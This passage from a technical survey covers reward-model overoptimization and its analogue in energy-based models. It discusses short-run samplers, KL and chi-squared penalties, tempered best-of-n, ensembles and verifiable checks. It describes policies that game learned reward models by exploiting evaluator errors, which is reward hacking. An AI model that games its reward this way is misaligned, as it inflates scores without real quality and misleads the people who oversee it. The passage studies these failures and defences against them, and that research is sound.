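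Since ∂E/∂a is x²/2, training stops when the average x² is the same for the samples and the data. The table gives the value of a at which this happens, and the spread of the samples when someone later runs the sampler for a different number of steps. The correct spread is always 1.

| Steps in training | Learned a | Spread at half the steps | Spread at the same steps | Spread at twice the steps | Spread after a very long run |
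|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three models produce perfect samples at the length used in training, so no one could tell from those samples that the first energy function is about 21 times too steep. It is that steep because it has to move samples from the noise to the data in ten steps, and in a longer run the same slope squeezes them into far too narrow a range. When the sampler runs for 1,000 steps in training, it settles long before it stops, so the energy function has to be right and the exact number of steps no longer matters.

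In the two-dimensional tests in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, samples from short MCMC runs again followed the true distribution, while the learned density was sharply concentrated and wrong.

### The price of an energy function that survives long runs

For real images, the remedy in that paper is to tune the noise so that the step size, ε, roughly matches the spread of the data in its narrowest direction. For images of 32 by 32 pixels with pixel values from −1 to 1, ε should be about 0.015. The network then has to balance its slope against the noise rather than the distance to the data, and taking extra steps brings the sampler closer to its steady state, as it normally would.

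When the chains started from noise, this took about 20,000 Langevin steps per weight update, 200 times as many as the short runs. Persistent chains cut the number to 500. The researchers kept 10,000 images in the buffer and advanced 100 of them at each update. As far as the researchers knew, the resulting models were the first of their kind whose long-run samples looked realistic.

The result was fragile in some respects. A high learning rate brought the old problem back, and the popular Adam training method seemed to interfere, so the researchers used a simpler one. They also set a lenient standard for a steady state. Langevin chains rarely cross from one kind of image to another, and the researchers accepted a long chain as approximately settled if it began somewhere plausible and its images stayed realistic.

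### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

Nijkamp and colleagues' companion paper concludes the opposite from the same facts. If short runs produce good images, a developer can keep the short-run sampler as the finished product and discard the energy function, which was needed only to guide it. The paper calls the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argues that it is still a valid model of the data.

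When training stops, the average of ∂E/∂w over the samples equals its average over the data, for every weight w. If the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, such as the amount of horizontal edge or of blue, then ∂E/∂w for each weight is the corresponding feature. So the samples contain as much horizontal edge and blue, on average, as the data. Statisticians call this moment matching. In a deep network, the features change with the weights and have no such simple names, but the same equation holds.

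The argument requires the training samples to be fair draws from the distribution that people will later use. This is true by construction if the starting noise, step size and number of steps stay the same, even if the sampler never reached its steady state. The evaluator's errors do no harm in regions the optimizer never reaches. This is the strongest argument for matched use, and it explains the middle column of the worked example.

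Nijkamp and colleagues obtained an FID of 23.0 on photographs of faces, compared with 32.7 for a well-known generative adversarial network of the time. Because each chain's output still depends on its starting noise, the sampler could also blend two faces smoothly by blending the noise they started from, which a sampler run to convergence cannot do.

The guarantee covers only averages of the features that the network has, and two quite different collections of images can have the same averages. It also assumes that training reaches the balance point, which may not exist when the sampler takes few steps unless the researchers add noise to the data. Their theory favours as many steps as is practical, because longer runs bring the sampler's output closer to the best fit that the model family allows. They wrote that their ultimate aim was still to learn valid energy functions.

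### Boltzmann machines that sample best at their training length

*Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane, 2021) showed that these effects occur in restricted Boltzmann machines as well as in convolutional networks. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an older and much simpler energy-based model, with one layer of on-off units for the data and one hidden layer. Its sampler updates each layer in turn, given the other.

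The researchers trained such machines on handwritten digits. During training, every chain started at random and ran for k steps, with k ranging from 10 to 10,000 across machines. They saved each machine at many points over about 200,000 updates, then sampled from the saved versions for different lengths of time and compared the samples with real digits. Late in training, every machine produced its best samples after about k steps. This held across several measures of quality, and the results on eight other data sets were qualitatively the same.

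For the first k steps, the probability that the machine assigned to its own samples rose towards the level of the real data. After k steps, it passed that level and kept rising while the samples got worse, which resembles the curves from reward model experiments. Machines trained with 10 steps, for example, began to produce far too many 1s.

Decelle and colleagues trace the effect to the mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs to forget where it started. An untrained machine has little structure, so chains move freely. As the machine learns to separate digits, chains spend longer stuck near each one. If k exceeds the mixing time, the machine learns a correct distribution and longer sampling does no harm. Once the mixing time exceeds k, the machine starts to depend on the exact length of the run. This happened after about 1,000 updates with 10 steps, about 10,000 updates with 500 steps,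 and about 100,000 updates with 10,000 steps. The same optimizer is therefore strong enough early in training but too weak later.

The starting point turned out to matter as much as the number of steps. The researchers compared three machines trained with 10 steps per update:

| Where the training chains started | Result of sampling from a random start |
|---|---|
| Real digits (contrastive divergence) | No recognizable digits, even after 100,000 steps |
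| Stored states (persistent chains) | Proper digits, but only after very long sampling |
| Random noise | Good digits after 10 steps |

The order was almost reversed when the machines were ranked by the probability they assigned to real data, the usual measure of fit. The machine that could not draw a digit scored high, while the one that drew digits immediately scored poorly. Persistent chains needed about 1,000 steps per update before their samples began to match those of the 10-step machine with random starts. Using an evaluator with its own optimizer therefore means keeping both the starting point and the number of steps. A good score on ordinary data does not show whether the evaluator can guide a search from a different starting point.

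### Models of 2025 and 2026 beyond their trained length

Short-run training is still common, mainly because longer runs take more computation. In *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026), going from 10 to 60 Langevin steps improved the images but doubled the computation needed for training. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) makes matched use a design principle. It fixes the sampler's starting point and the moves it proposes, then trains only the energy used to accept or reject those moves. The training objective depends directly on the sampler's output after K steps, not on its steady state.

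In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) applied the approach to images of 256 by 256 pixels and achieved quality comparable to that of diffusion models. They trained with 40-step runs and then tried longer ones. Below, precision is roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of the variety in real images that the generated images cover.

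| Sampling steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Running for 50% more steps than in training halves the FID, so the trained length is not the best one for this model. But the samples become less varied from the first extra steps, as they gather around the most typical images of each class. By 80 steps, the loss of variety outweighs the gain in sharpness. The worked example shows an extreme case of the same narrowing.

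The trained length is also hard to define here, because 99% of the chains in training began from stored states. Most of them therefore continued earlier runs, and the energy function faced more search than 40 steps suggests. To keep the energy function matched to its sampler, Lee and colleagues put only the 40-step states into the buffer, even when they sampled for longer. They also added a training term that favours energy functions their sampler can descend easily, which strengthens the match. The sampler is also far from a true Langevin sampler. At their step size of 500, the exact rule requires noise of about 32, and they used 0.05. Their tests went up to 120 steps and do not show what a run of many thousands would produce.

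Another way to make an energy function robust is to vary the optimizer during training. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes language models that predict the next piece of text by descending an energy function over candidate predictions. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues trained these models with only two or three descent steps, because longer runs made training unstable. The training loss measured the error in the final prediction, and its gradient passed back through all the steps to adjust the energy function. They randomized both the number of steps and the step size, then removed one kind of variation at a time and tested the resulting models on unfamiliar bracket-matching problems.

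When training varied both the number of steps and the step size, a longer descent improved the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 7.2%. With a fixed number of steps, a longer descent brought no improvement, and with a fixed step size it made predictions 1.5% worse. Variation in training therefore seems to be why the energy function tolerated longer runs. However, the evidence comes from one data set, and removing the random noise from the descent raised the gain to 17.2%, so more varied training paths did not always help.

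Gladstone and colleagues argue that combining the evaluator and the generator in one model avoids the adversarial behaviour seen when the two are separate. But in their appendix, when they drew several predictions and kept the one with the lowest energy, choosing among ten was sometimes worse than choosing among two. They suspect that the larger search had found predictions that had low energy but were not good. The problem shrank as the models trained on more data. Training had used descent on the energy, without selection among candidates, so best-of-n was a new optimizer for these energy functions, and it selected for their errors much as it does with reward models.

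### An energy function that improves far past its training length

The clearest exception to the rule is *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). Its models solve puzzles by descending an energy function over an internal state, which a small output layer translates into an answer. For hard Sudoku puzzles, training used at most four segments of descent, or 78 steps, while testing allowed 64 segments, or 1,344 steps.

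| Segments in testing | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0% |
| 16 | 96.8% |
| 32 | 98.7% |
| 64 | 99.4% |

Accuracy was still rising at about 17 times the length of the longest run in training. Choosing the lowest-energy result of eight attempts raised it to 99.9%, so this energy function also worked for selecting results in a best-of-n search.

Randomization explains only a little of this. Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size in training, and fixing the step size lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 97.6%. A larger part seems to come from a term in the training loss that trains the descent to stop at states that give the correct answer and to keep moving from states that give a wrong one. Removing this term lowered accuracy to 45.3%, but that drop exaggerates its importance because the term also determined when training runs stopped. Adding a separate learned stopping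 signal brought accuracy back to 92.4%. The remaining difference of about 6.5 points is a better estimate of the term's own contribution.

The short-run image models, by contrast, are not trained on where a long run ends up, so their steady state is a by-product and usually a bad one. The puzzle model's training target includes the end state, so a run that has found the answer tends to stay there. When the researchers stopped each run once the energy surface was nearly flat, the average run took 5.6 segments and accuracy did not change. Most puzzles did not need most of the 64 segments, but the extra time helped the few runs that had not yet settled.

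Sudoku suits this method because each puzzle has a single correct answer to use in the training loss. The same researchers had more trouble with mazes, where the task is to find the shortest path. Their standard energy function adds up a contribution from each cell of the maze, and it learned negative contributions for cells on the path. A detour could then have lower energy than the shortest path. They removed this incentive by forcing every contribution to be zero or more. The flaw closely resembles reward models' bias toward long answers, and it appeared even though the evaluator had trained on its own optimizer's output throughout.

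### How far the results carry over to reward models

A frozen reward model has no equivalent of the matched length, because it is never trained on what its optimizer finds. An energy function is trained against its optimizer's outputs at every update, and Lee and colleagues ran 50,000 updates. If the sampler finds an unrealistic image with low energy, the next update raises that image's energy. Taken literally, the rule would let developers use a frozen reward model only on outputs that nobody has optimized. The moment-matching argument doesn't apply to such a model either, because no step in its training makes optimized outputs resemble good ones. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did rise for a while under optimization, but where they peaked depended on the reward model's errors, not on any optimization strength used in its training.

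The parallel is much closer for a reward model that developers retrain on the policy's latest outputs. A policy that keeps its weights between rounds resembles a persistent chain, because each round starts where the last one ended. The Boltzmann machine trained with persistent chains could guide a sampler from a random start only very slowly. If the comparison holds, a reward model retrained alongside one policy through a long training run may likewise be a poor guide for a new policy that starts from the beginning. This is a conjecture from a very different kind of model, but developers could test it with little extra work by training a fresh copy of the original policy against the final reward model.

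Energy-based models and reward models learn from different sources. Energy-based training can treat every sample as a negative example because it aims to imitate the data, and it stops when the network rates the samples as highly as the data. Users of a reward model usually want outputs better than any in the training set. They cannot mark down everything the policy produces, since some of it may be the improvement they want, so each new batch of outputs needs fresh labels from people or from a stronger evaluator.

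A sampler is also much easier to hold constant than a policy. A starting distribution, a step size and a number of steps describe a short-run sampler almost completely. A reinforcement learning run depends on the policy network, the prompts, the learning rate and the penalty, and developers regularly replace the policy with a more capable one. Each replacement is a new optimizer, so an evaluator restricted to its original optimizer would not stay usable for long.

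The restriction also rules out uses that can be valuable. Lee and colleagues used their energy function to recognize images unlike its training data, which involves no sampling. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for three diffusion models. Discarding the energy function, as the companion paper proposed in 2019, would have lost this ability. Lee and colleagues also added energy functions together to place several objects in one scene, so the sampler used a combined function it had not been trained with. It placed a single object correctly in 96% of scenes, two in 77% and three in 27%. If errors on different objects were independent, the figure for three would be about 87%. A diffusion model built for the same task declined almost as steeply, from 86% to 26%, so the difficulty is not unique to energy functions.

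## The case for limiting how far an evaluator is optimized

Developers with a frozen reward model have no matched optimizer, but they can limit how strongly they optimize a policy against it. The argument for doing so is that a reward model is fairly accurate on outputs like those it was trained on and unreliable elsewhere. Making it accurate everywhere would take far more data, so it is easier to keep the policy where the scores are fairly accurate.

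Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a reward model's accuracy differs between responses that its training data supports and responses that it doesn't. They collected responses that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning and counted a response as supported if every token (a word or part of a word) was a possible continuation according to a language model of the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold evaluator on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, not far above chance. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

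### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Early stopping means measuring real quality at intervals and keeping the version of the policy that did best. This requires a measure other than the proxy score, such as human ratings. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, early stopping would have kept the policy from step 240 and avoided the later decline. For best-of-n, the equivalent is a cap on n.

A KL penalty works without measurements during the run. The policy settles where moving further would increase the penalty more than the score. But the best size for the penalty depends on the evaluator's errors, so choosing it still requires real measurements before the run.

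Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, though popular, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They trained policies with several penalty sizes and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence reached. All the runs followed the same curve, so at a given KL divergence a penalized policy was no better than an unpenalized one. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. PPO's built-in restraint on each update also slows the drift from the starting policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why. They warn that the whole result may be sensitive to their training settings.

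This is a good objection to the idea that a KL penalty makes the search itself safer, but a much weaker one to limits in general. Stopping early is useful, and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point without anyone having to halt the run at the right step. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) optimized a language model against a small reward model and measured the result with a larger one. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

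### A penalty that reacts more strongly to rare outputs

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an output that has become 22,000 times as likely counts as only about 10. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one, so the same output counts as about 22,000. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared divergence for this reason.

The difference shows in the ideal policies. Instead of multiplying each output's starting probability by exp(score/b), as under a KL penalty, the ideal policy with a penalty of b times half the chi-squared divergence multiplies it by

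(score − λ) / b, or by zero if that is negative

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For small score differences the two rules nearly agree, because exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small. They part ways on extreme scores. In the earlier worked example, the KL penalty at b = 1 let a flaw worth 10 undeserved points spread from one output in 100,000 to 18% of them. Under the chi-squared penalty the multiplier is about 11, so the flaw appears in 0.011% of outputs.

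However, a chi-squared penalty limits outputs that deserve their high scores just as much as those that don't, so an output that deserves its 10-point lead also becomes only 11 times as likely. The penalty therefore suits tasks where the starting policy already produces good outputs fairly often, but it forgoes much of the possible improvement where good outputs are very rare.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's outputs. If gains are measured in standard deviations, then

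true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

A developer can estimate everything on the right-hand side, because r requires true labels only for ordinary outputs. If the result is above zero, the policy has improved. But the guarantee soon disappears as the number of draws grows. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.44 standard deviations with 4 draws, 0.19 with 16, and nothing with 32. Real evaluators have done much better than this worst case. For example, Gao and colleagues' gold scores kept rising well beyond 32 draws.

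In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a gold score of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. The KL runs varied by 0.27 between random seeds, so the difference is too small to show which penalty is better. For both penalties, the researchers picked the size that gave the highest gold score, which developers without a gold evaluator cannot do.

Their other experiments suggest that what the penalty compares matters more. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the policy chose insulin doses under a hand-written proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting policy in every dose and still, over time, move the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual actions gave no improvement over the starting policy, while penalizing changes in the states the policy reached, together with its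 actions there, raised the true reward from −72.6 to −47.6. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

### Best-of-n with a separate limit

In ordinary best-of-n, a single number does two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that a good response is among the draws, and it also gives the evaluator's errors more chances to win. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive what this costs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then, apart from constant factors, best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy by at most

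C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

Here ε is the evaluator's typical error (root mean squared error) on the starting policy's responses, and C measures how rare the ideal policy's responses are under the starting policy. The part with C shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The part with √n grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely. This can multiply the mean squared error by as much as n, and therefore its root by as much as √n.

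The best n balances the two parts and leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) in the worst case. No method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε. If good responses are not rare and ε is 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.01 for perfectly tuned best-of-n and about 0.001 for the best possible method.

Huang and colleagues reach that better rate by sampling from the chi-squared policy described above. Their algorithm draws n responses, scores them and uses the scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepting each with probability proportional to its score minus λ and rejecting any that score below λ. The user gets the first accepted response. Drawing more responses only brings the algorithm closer to the same fixed policy, so the penalty b sets the strength of optimization and n can be as large as the available compute allows.

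They tested the method with four reward models and up to 8,192 draws on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from a broad knowledge test. With the weakest reward model on school mathematics, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the starting policy, while the new method was 0.9% more accurate. The new method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers used the best b for each combination but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Where best-of-n reduced accuracy, the new method mostly just avoided that harm, since such a weak evaluator left little room for improvement.

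*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tempers best-of-n differently, by making selection pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network on familiar data and tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar data. The paper proves that this beats plain best-of-n, but in a deliberately simplified setting that it does not present as a realistic model of language.

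### Limits based on what the evaluator knows

KL and chi-squared penalties both measure distance from the starting policy. That distance is only a proxy for the reward model's accuracy, since the model may be right about some distant outputs and wrong about some nearby ones.

Dai and colleagues instead base the limit on the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO estimates how much reward to expect after each token. Their method sets this estimate to the lowest possible value for tokens that the training data do not support and leaves it unchanged for the rest. Within the supported region, the policy can move any distance from its starting point to raise its score. The method adds little computation because a single network produces the score and predicts the next token, with a separate output layer for each.

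The policy provably converges to the best one that uses only supported tokens. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a language model gives nearly every token some probability, so "unsupported" has to mean "below some threshold". The reward model is also wrong about a quarter of the time inside the supported region, and the limit does not correct those errors.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the limit to individual updates. Their training method samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An error in the score does most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average. For each response, they compute the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move it to the other side.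 This distance is

D = |score − group average| / (distance of the response's internal features from the group's average features)

They then multiply the response's update by 1 − e/D, where e is a tolerance they set from the current batch. A response with D = 2e counts half as much as usual. If D is smaller than e, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses.

In tests on summarization and instruction following, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of Dai and colleagues' method and others. It also needs neither the reward model's training data nor a second reward model. But because it varies only the final layer, it can miss some flaws. If the rest of the network represents a flawed response in the same way as a good one, no change to the final layer will separate them, and the update can look safe.

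### How much optimization a data set can support

All these tools require developers to choose a limit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how it should depend on the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget in nats. Once K exceeds log M, a larger budget brings nothing more.

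The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. Hypothetical researchers choose M pairs of responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. A policy then receives the comparison results and picks a relevant response.

The upper bound has two parts, one of which comes from the limit on KL divergence. A policy that selects responses without regard to quality gets average quality. If quality is normally distributed, raising that average by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a policy limited to K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

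The other half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them yields average quality. Therefore, whatever reward model is used, no policy can do better than the best relevant response in the data, and the best of 2pM normal draws is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

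To show that the bound is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. A policy that follows this ranking can use a budget of log √(2M) nats, a little over half of log M. The table gives both figures for when every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1).

| Comparisons (M) | Most KL the data could support, log M (nats) | KL the full ranking can use (nats) | Ceiling on the gain, √(2 log M) (standard deviations) |
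|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 600,000 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

300,000 comparisons support at most about 12.6 nats of optimization, and doubling the data adds log 2, or 0.7 nats. (The bound as proved has 2M in place of M, which also adds 0.7.) More data of the same kind therefore raises the limit very slowly, and doubling the limit to 25 nats would take 90 billion comparisons.

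In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

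For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The √(log M) fit remained good for the larger proxies, when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the exact form is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. Every fit had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment did not test the law's constants. The figure of 12.6 is a prediction from theory, because the experiment did not train a policy by reinforcement learning and 8,192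 draws amount to only 8.0 nats.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that learning that one response is good reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalize from the responses they have seen to new ones. The fraction p represents this generalization very roughly, and the budget is sensitive to it. If p were 1/1,000, as it would be if comparisons helped only with their own prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support 5.7 nats instead of 12.6. The assumption that quality is normally distributed seems less important, because the law fit the experiment even though the gold scores were visibly skewed. The model also assumes that pairs are chosen without knowledge of quality, so it does not cover developers who use early results to decide what to compare next.

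The law gives a ceiling on what the data can justify, but it does not make log M a safe distance. The proofs use an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected quality given the data. With such a proxy, the average proxy score equals the average true reward, so excess optimization is useless but not harmful. In real experiments, gold scores fall because the proxies are not ideal, and the law does not predict where those scores peak. The law also does not imply that reinforcement learning runs should stop at 12.6 nats, since much of their KL comes from changes unrelated to the score and they may still be improving.

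### When errors have heavy tails

A theorem by Kwa and colleagues shows that a KL limit can also fail outright if the evaluator's errors have heavy tails. Their construction raises the score with almost no KL by making outputs that score above some high threshold t appear with frequency c/t. This adds at least about c points to the average score, because c/t of the outputs now score more than t.

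The table shows this calculation for c = 10 with a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New frequency of scores above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) | Chi-squared with the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

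As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points approaches zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats with the light tail. A chi-squared penalty would stop this policy, because the chi-squared divergence (last column) rises with the threshold. That protection also fails if the tail is so heavy that the score has infinite variance.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues' tests on open reward models suggested light tails, and developers can rule out the problem by capping the score. A cap is harmless when extreme scores are nearly always errors, but it would be a bad idea for a trading program rewarded by profit, where huge gains and losses are real and the program should take them into account.

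Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model are a poor explanation for the failures that researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on the output's quality, and that the features that raise the score undeservedly also make the output worse. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training against reward models has worked as well as it has.

### A claim that caution backfires

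Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that cautious initial training can make later overoptimization worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data at three levels of caution, defined by how closely it had to stay to the original model. They then optimized each version against the average of three small reward models and tracked its real accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They suggest that a more cautious model writes less varied responses, which fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

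If this were true, it would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on limits, but the evidence is weak. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The damage measure divides the proxy score and accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the result, and a starting score close to zero would make the proxy ratio extremely large. A problem of this kind probably occurred, because the difference was negative for most of the run and reached minus three million for the least cautious policy.

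The proposed mechanism also has little support. The randomness of the three policies' outputs was almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in the appendix shows that caution increases randomness, the opposite of what the paper's argument requires. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with the caution setting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a cautious start from that of a stronger penalty later. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests on more settings, models and tasks. Their warning that staying close to the starting policy does not guarantee staying where the reward model is accurate is still reasonable, but Dai and colleagues had already argued this on better evidence.

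### Replacing the evaluator with a check

The strictest limit is to not optimize against a learned evaluator at all. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took this approach in 2025 for the large-scale reasoning training behind its model DeepSeek-R1. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and ran its code against tests. Another rule rewarded the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long runs, and because retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the process.

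In Huang and colleagues' formula, a perfect check has ε = 0, so the part that grows with n disappears and more search can only help. This is the best argument for using checks wherever they exist, and it explains why developers can run such training for so long without the limits described above.

A program that checks a model's output catches only the errors it tests for. One that compares final answers will accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test and still contain a bug. Many tasks can't be checked this way at all, because nobody can write a program that decides whether an essay is insightful, a summary keeps what matters to its reader, or a piece of advice is wise.

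DeepSeek returned to learned reward models to make DeepSeek-R1 helpful and harmless in general conversation. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking.

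## The case for combining several evaluators

Limiting the optimizer leaves the evaluator's mistakes in place. Developers can instead train several evaluators and score every output with all of them. If only one evaluator overrates a flaw, an output with that flaw gains little. In the earlier worked example, one evaluator's 10-point error let a flaw spread to 18% of the ideal policy's outputs. If only one of five evaluators makes this error, the flaw adds two points to their average score and appears in about 0.007% of outputs. The argument depends on the evaluators making different mistakes.

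### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest combination is the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score that any member gives. A variance penalty marks an output down when the members disagree about it:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies these rules to three outputs, with λ = 0.5.

| Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
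|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 (one member overrates a flaw) | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 (one member misses a real merit) | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 (all members overrate a flaw) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The worst-case rule works as long as one member scores a flawed output correctly, but one mistakenly low score can also cause a good response to be rejected. If every member overrates the flawed output, all three rules fail.

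A 2024 paper introduced a fourth method, WARM, which averages the members' weights instead of their scores. This produces one network that takes no more compute to run than a single evaluator. The members must start from the same pretrained network, because the weights of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to each other.

Taking the minimum score is also meaningful only if the evaluators' scores share a common zero. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores added constants, so one evaluator may score everything five points lower than the others. The worst-case rule would then depend on that evaluator alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

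### Five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The gold evaluator had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and most of the proxies 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed changed only the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Because human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, the researchers also ran the main experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

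Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. The gold score declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but never under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. With noisy labels, each ensemble's choice beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whether the ensemble used the mean or one of the two cautious rules. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% to 74% for the mean and the variance penalty.

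The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance, and the ensembles stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. In the main comparison, the researchers used gold scores to choose each method's KL penalty.

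The choice of rule also mattered more here. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), the policy trained on the mean beat single-model policies only 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the worst-case rule and 59% for the variance penalty. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy was apparently finding outputs that a few members overrated, and the mean did too little to discourage it.

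Coste and colleagues found that expanding an ensemble beyond four members brought little benefit. They also found that validation loss did not identify the members that would fail. The member with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

### Reward models that agree until a policy is optimized

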